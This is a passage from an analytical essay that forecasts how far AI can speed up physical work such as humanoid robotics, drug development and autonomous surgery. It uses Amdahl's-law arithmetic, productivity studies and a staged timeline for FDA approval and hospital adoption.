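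Robot companies can also fix a fault in a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses, and it could update the cars remotely. But the whole fleet shares the same weaknesses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at the same time.

### Batteries

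Figure's 2025 model has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and runs for about five hours, so it uses around 460 watts on average. A ten-hour shift takes two full charges. Adding a second battery would less than double the running time, because the motors would have to carry about ten more kilograms at typical energy densities. The motors can also overheat, because they draw current even when they only hold an arm still, and that current turns into heat. This may explain some of the trouble in the pig operations.

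Humanoids have a much smaller power problem than nanorobots. A one-micrometre device powered by glucose from the blood would have about a thousandth of the power it needs to hold its place in an artery, and nobody could give it a fresh battery. A humanoid's battery holds half the energy it needs for a long shift, and the Chinese company UBTech has shown a robot that swaps its own battery in about three minutes. Batteries make humanoids more expensive to use, but they are unlikely to be the bottleneck.

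### Parts, factories and the Optimus forecasts

A humanoid needs motors, gears and sensors in unusual sizes, and often no supplier makes them in quantity. 易 reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the weakest supplier determines how many robots Tesla can finish. At the planned rate of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla's suppliers would have to deliver about 200 million parts a week. Musk considers manufacturing at scale at least ten times as hard as design, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026).

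He learned this after making several forecasts.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| July 2024 | Useful robots at work inside Tesla in 2025 | Missed: in January 2026 he said none was doing useful factory work |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, "hopefully" | No outside deliveries; he now expects the first around the end of 2027 |
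| January 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed; Tesla still publishes no output figures |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

The last forecast comes from EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Musk's forecasts were right about the prototype but wrong about every later stage, much like those of the driverless-car companies. However, Tesla started production in Fremont, California, in October, on a line that should eventually make a million robots a year. Musk expects the line to need at least another year to reach full speed.

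Other companies have done better. UBTech planned to ship 2,000 to 3,000 of its industrial humanoids in 2026 and has since raised the figure to 5,000, according to 杨. Musk's forecasts are therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, although UBTech was already shipping robots and its target is modest and covers only the current year.

Freitas and Merkle also found it much easier to design a machine than to make one, and this is where the comparison with nanorobots holds best. But a patient would need trillions of respirocytes to benefit, whereas a single humanoid can do useful work. A robot company can therefore start by selling a hundred and use the income and experience to build the next thousand.

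### Proving that a robot is safe

An emergency stop usually cuts a machine's power. An industrial arm bolted to the floor then freezes, but a robot on two legs falls over. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres up lands with about as much energy as a six-kilogram bowling ball dropped from ten metres. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits with 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A factory that follows his advice has to keep its humanoids and workers apart, so it loses much of the benefit of a robot that fits into spaces made for people.

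Driverless cars are hard to prove safe because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Waymo's 3,600 cars would take about four months at the same pace, or eight if they spent half their time parked.

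Drug trials are very different, because more devices don't make patients fall ill or recover any sooner. Robots also face lighter regulation. No American agency has to approve a factory robot before it goes on sale, and carmakers certify their own vehicles, although California requires permits for driverless taxis. Certification therefore probably delays most robots by less than the roughly ten years a new drug spends in trials and review.

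Medical humanoids are the exception, because they would need FDA permission like any other surgical device. They would also have to be sterile. Hospitals sterilise instruments with high-pressure steam, and no part of a current commercial humanoid is built to survive it. Liang and colleagues therefore put gloves over the robot's arms for the pig operations.

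## How far AI can shorten physical work

The forecasters who expected medical nanorobots by the 2020s assumed that people would do the research. Forecasters today can also count on AI. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have begun producing original proofs for long-standing mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If AI can design a medical device many times faster than people can, the device should reach patients sooner, though how much sooner depends mostly on the steps after design.

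### Adding up an uneven speed-up

Suppose a project consists of several steps, one after another. Step i would take tᵢ years without AI, and AI makes it sᵢ times as fast. The total time is

T = Σ tᵢ/sᵢ

Computer engineers call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

Take an invented medical device that would need 15 years without AI.

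| Step | Years without AI | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 10 times | 0.5 |
| Bench and animal work | 4 | 2 times | 2 |
| Human trials | 6 | 1.2 times | 5 |
| Whole project | 15 | 2 times | 7.5 |

Although design is ten times as fast, the whole project is only twice as fast. Making design instant would save only another half a year. Even if bench work were instant too, the trials would still take five years. Speeding up the trials by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.2 would save a full year.

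The speed-ups are invented, but their order has a basis. Design is done on a computer, so AI can work on it at its own pace. Anim
studies have to last long enough for side effects to appear, and faster computing doesn't make patients recover sooner. AI can still help with trials by finding suitable patients, preparing documents and analysing data.

The formula requires a time for every step, and nobody knows those times for the respirocyte. Mass assembly of diamondoid parts might take 10 years of research or 50, or it might never work. If AI tripled the pace of that research, 50 years would become about 17, which is still a long wait.

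### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the time for one project that succeeds, but most medical projects fail. If a company tests ten drugs at once, each with the usual 8% chance of approval, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Each drug takes just as long to develop, but patients are much more likely to have a treatment at the end of the decade. Cheap design makes it easier to find ten candidates, but does not remove the cost of the trials.

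AI could also choose better drug candidates. Seven in ten fail in phase 2. If AI doubled the share that pass, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, with no change in T.

Removing a step saves all the time it would have taken. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, replacing them partly with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. In the hypothetical project, halving the remaining bench and animal work would save a year, twice as much as making design instant. But someone must first run experiments to show that a model predicts harm as well as animal tests do.

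Rules can change as well. In June 2025 the FDA offered to review selected drugs in one to two months, compared with an average of over a year. Companies had already saved a lot of time on COVID-19 vaccines by overlapping trial phases. Neither change required AI, though many promising candidates might push regulators to go further.

These omissions mostly make the formula too pessimistic about AI, but leaving out queues makes it too optimistic. If AI sends ten times as many designs to the same laboratories, each design waits longer, and bench work could take more time than before.

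### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast for medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His argument, as excerpted in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, begins by observing that a tiny number of researchers make most major discoveries, often several each. This suggests skill rather than luck, so a large number of skilled AI researchers should produce many more discoveries.

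He was open to even faster progress over the decade, but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". His reason was similar to the one behind the formula: experiments have a minimum duration, and researchers have to test and revise a certain number of times, however clever they are. He thought a lot of work could be done in parallel within that limit.

The hypothetical project can't go more than three times as fast unless its trials shorten further, so a tenfold speed-up looks impossible there. But Amodei forecast how much progress would happen in a year, which can rise tenfold if ten times as many projects run at once, even if each still takes years.

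Parallel work helps less when each project depends on the results of the one before. A century has room for six 15-year projects in sequence, but ten years has room for only one, even if it takes just 7.5 years. Amodei's forecast therefore requires researchers to learn most of what they need from cells, animals and early patients, without waiting for a finished product. They can probably do this for many drugs, but it would be harder for an implant whose main faults appear after a decade of wear.

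### Speed limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that its economic effects would take decades to spread even if its abilities grew quickly.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, with speed limits at every stage. He argues that AI companies have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing. Makers can discover a product's faults only once it is in use, and people adopt products at human speed. His example is self-driving, which took decades.

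He illustrates diffusion with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. A hospital that buys surgical robots may similarly have to retrain its staff and change who is responsible for what.

The slides also include a 2024 survey, which found that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so these figures are better evidence that adoption started slowly than that it will stay slow.

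In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that "a long causal chain" lies between better AI and its effects on society, and extend it to AI that improves itself. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The reply is partly right, because AI, unlike the electric motor, might help redesign the workplace around itself. In a hospital, it might plan the new layout, write the training manuals and run some of the departments. The hospital's patients, insurers and lawyers would still have to accept the result.

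### An industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that physical industry could also grow very fast, in three stages.

At first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive and organisations about three times as effective, while the number of manual workers doubled. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years. This stage requires no new robots, so problems with robot hands and batteries wouldn't prevent this increase.

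Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought thinks that with present physical technology and AI that can do all the mental work, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Ten doublings would multiply it by about a thousand.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached a similar rate using US input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. He calculated how quickly the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. In an interview on Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, he defends annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His calculation depends heavily on free labour, because robots would have to do the work of electricians, miners and everyone else whose job involves physical skill.

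Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The only component that seriously limits production is the high-precision reducer, a gear that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Present supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output at the time of the estimate.

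A thirtyfold increase is about five doublings, which would take 15 years at the average rate for robots and five years at Forethought's rate. For now, the number of humanoids is growing faster than either rate. Counterpoint's total for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times its total for the same period of 2025. At that pace, the annual total would rise from about 44,000 to the limit set by the supply of reducers in under two years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit as demand grows, but they will have to build new plants.

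The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. These machines are close to Drexler's assembler, and Forethought puts this stage after the robot factories. The absence of medical nanorobots is therefore not much evidence against the first two stages, which rely on machines of ordinary size.

### A forecast of skill alone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before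 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland's team calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

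Both milestones concern mental work. If the forecast is right, design in the invented project could take almost no time by 2028, which would save half a year compared with the tenfold speed-up. Larger savings would depend on how much such an AI could shorten the work in laboratories, factories and trials, which is what the optimists and the sceptics disagree about most. Amodei and Forethought expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to find ways around many slow steps, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the limits to lie outside the AI, where more intelligence helps less.

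### Laboratories with more ideas than they can test

So far, AI has sped up the thinking in science more than the experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would mean working about 1.2 times as fast.

About 44% of the scientists said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited people through online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent AI users.

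A longer backlog can be useful. If AI helps a laboratory choose the 10 most promising ideas from 100 instead of from 20, the same number of experiments should lead to more discoveries. But if most of the extra ideas are poor, scientists have to spend time rejecting them. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI already spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

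Easier verification is also the main reason mathematics has moved faster than medicine. A computer can check a proposed mathematical solution at almost no cost, so AI can generate huge numbers of solutions and keep the ones that work. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou of Stanford, who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that they handle a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

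Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) provides a rough estimate of the difference between fields. Its researchers classified 207,049 research sessions with the company's AI. Data gathering takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), and physical tasks saw hardly any use. The researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much scientific output could rise on the same budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports these results:

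| Field | With current AI, widely adopted | If AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and statistics | About 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Laboratory sciences | 1.41 times (chemistry) | 3 to 4 times |

Scientists in the laboratory fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work went no faster and the rest of their work became instant, the formula would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times. Anthropic's figure is higher, probably because its model measures output for a fixed budget. A laboratory that spends less on analysis and writing can pay to run more experiments at the same time. But the model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, so the true gain could be smaller.

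Researchers at OpenAI, which sells AI to scientists as Anthropic and Google do, found something similar. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Almost all the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes people better at physical work, which surveys can't show. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on standard biology tasks, such as keeping cells alive and copying DNA.

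Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The experiment was meant to detect a difference in completion rates, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could hardly have detected any but a very large one.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through almost every procedure. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

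The AI gave good step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful source, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

This is the closest thing to a test of Forethought's first stage, in which AI directs human workers. Forethought's estimate that workers would become twice as productive falls within the plausible range, though success rates and productivity are different measures. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes about DNA. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected the person's technique might do much better than one that waits for questions.

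### More code, fewer extra products

Software is a useful comparison because developing it requires no animals, patients or factories. If AI multiplied the output of finished software, we could blame medicine's slower progress on physical work. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that even software has slow steps.

A study followed more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, according to MIT Sloan, and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total app use did not.

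Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the human steps between writing code and releasing it. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for the product. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other.

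A simple model shows what such a low value implies. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted coding and H the amount of other human work, both starting at 1 and counting equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite A would raise output by only 26%, so any large further gain has to come from the human side. The equal weights are an assumption, so the 24% is close to the measured 30% partly by luck.

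The elasticity could change, because it describes companies where people still reviewed the code. AI that could review and release software reliably would turn some of H into A. Medicine has the same human steps and physical ones too, so it should be slower to benefit.

### AI-designed drugs

AI can shorten drug design, but the time saved is of limited value if the drug doesn't get through human trials. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner began human trials of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They had designed it with AI in under a year, and said that design usually took about four and a half years. They dropped the drug after the phase 1 trial.

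Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. The project took about two and a half years to reach its first human trial, and volunteers received the first doses in late 2021. In June 2025 the developers published the results of a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily produce a different result.

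By then, human testing had taken longer than everything before it, and the drug had not reached phase 3. If AI cuts the time before trials from five years to two and a half, and trials and review still take the average 10.5 years, the whole path shrinks from 15.5 years to 13.

A higher success rate would probably matter more. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how drugs discovered with AI had done in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88%, compared with the usual 52%. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. If both rates held and the later steps went as usual, about 18% of such drugs would reach the market instead of 8%. But with only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so it may be no better than the usual 29%.

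AI has improved considerably since those drugs were designed, and the newest evidence concerns the earliest steps. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that its models had designed proteins that attach to 14 out of 15 targets. Depending on the model and method, 22–35% of the designs worked. A specialist used to need weeks or months for each target. Saving three months is worthwhile, but it shortens a 15-year path by less than 2%.

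Hall wrote in September that AI had not sped up drug discovery nearly as much as it had advanced mathematics. Anthropic has started its own search for drugs against neglected diseases, according to R&D World, though it has not said what it would do with a promising candidate. Decisive trial results for most drugs that today's models design will come in the 2030s, so it is too early to conclude that AI has failed to improve drugs.

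### Forecasting each stage separately

A forecast for an AI-controlled machine, like one for a nanorobot, should name four stages: AI has the skill, a machine can use it reliably, regulators approve the machine, and the machine is in wide use. Each stage needs a clear definition, an estimate of the wait after the previous stage, and evidence from a similar case.

A robot that removes gallbladders while a surgeon supervises but doesn't control it could build on existing technology. Hospitals already have thousands of surgical robots that a person controls. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery by itself. It succeeded with all eight gallbladders it tried, though these came from dead pigs, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing.

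The waits in the table are rough judgements, chosen to show the method. Each range should have about an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

| Stage | What would count | Main evidence | Wait in years | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill | Whole operations on live pigs, with results as good as a surgeon's | The 2025 tests and fast progress in AI | 1 to 4 | 2, so late 2028 |
| Working machine | Sterile, uniform robots that repeat this hundreds of times | Existing surgical robots | 1 to 4 | 2, so late 2030 |
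| Approval | The FDA allows its sale | An average of 4½ years for high-risk devices | 3 to 8 | 5, so late 2035 |
| Wide use | One in ten US gallbladder removals | Earlier surgical robots | 5 to 15 | 8, so late 2043 |

The last wait is the longest because hospitals adopt new methods slowly. The FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot in 2000. Kyle Sheetz and colleagues found that surgeons in Michigan still used robots in only 1.8% of general surgery operations in 2012, and in 15.1% in 2018. An autonomous system might spread faster if it ran on robots that hospitals already own.

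The central estimates add up to 17 years. If AI had the skill tomorrow, the total would fall to 15. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates could shorten every stage, say to half a year for the skill, one year for the machine, four for approval and six for adoption. Wide use would then come in mid-2038, and approval and adoption would still take 10 of the 11.5 years.

Adding all the short waits gives 10 years and adding all the long ones gives 31, but the four stages are unlikely to all go well or all go badly. If the delays are independent, we can square the gap between each stage's central estimate and its short or long wait, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about 13 to 25 years, or from late 2039 to late 2051. A fatal accident could delay several stages at once, so the true range is probably wider.

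These dates also assume that every stage succeeds. Suppose the chances are 95% for the skill, 80% for the machine, 70% for approval and 70% for wide use. The machine's figure is lower than the skill's because forecasts of physical technology have been wrong more often than forecasts of computing. Multiplying the four gives a 37% chance that every stage succeeds. Late 2043 is the central date if they all do, so the chance of wide use by then is about half of 37%, or less than one in five.

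Dividing the forecast into stages also makes it easier to revise. If a robot completes the pig operations in 2027, a year early, the later dates also come a year earlier, but the estimated time for approval stays at five years until there is news about approval itself. If the FDA agreed to clear these robots one surgical step at a time, starting with stitching, hospitals could begin using them before they could do a whole operation, and the last two stages would overlap.
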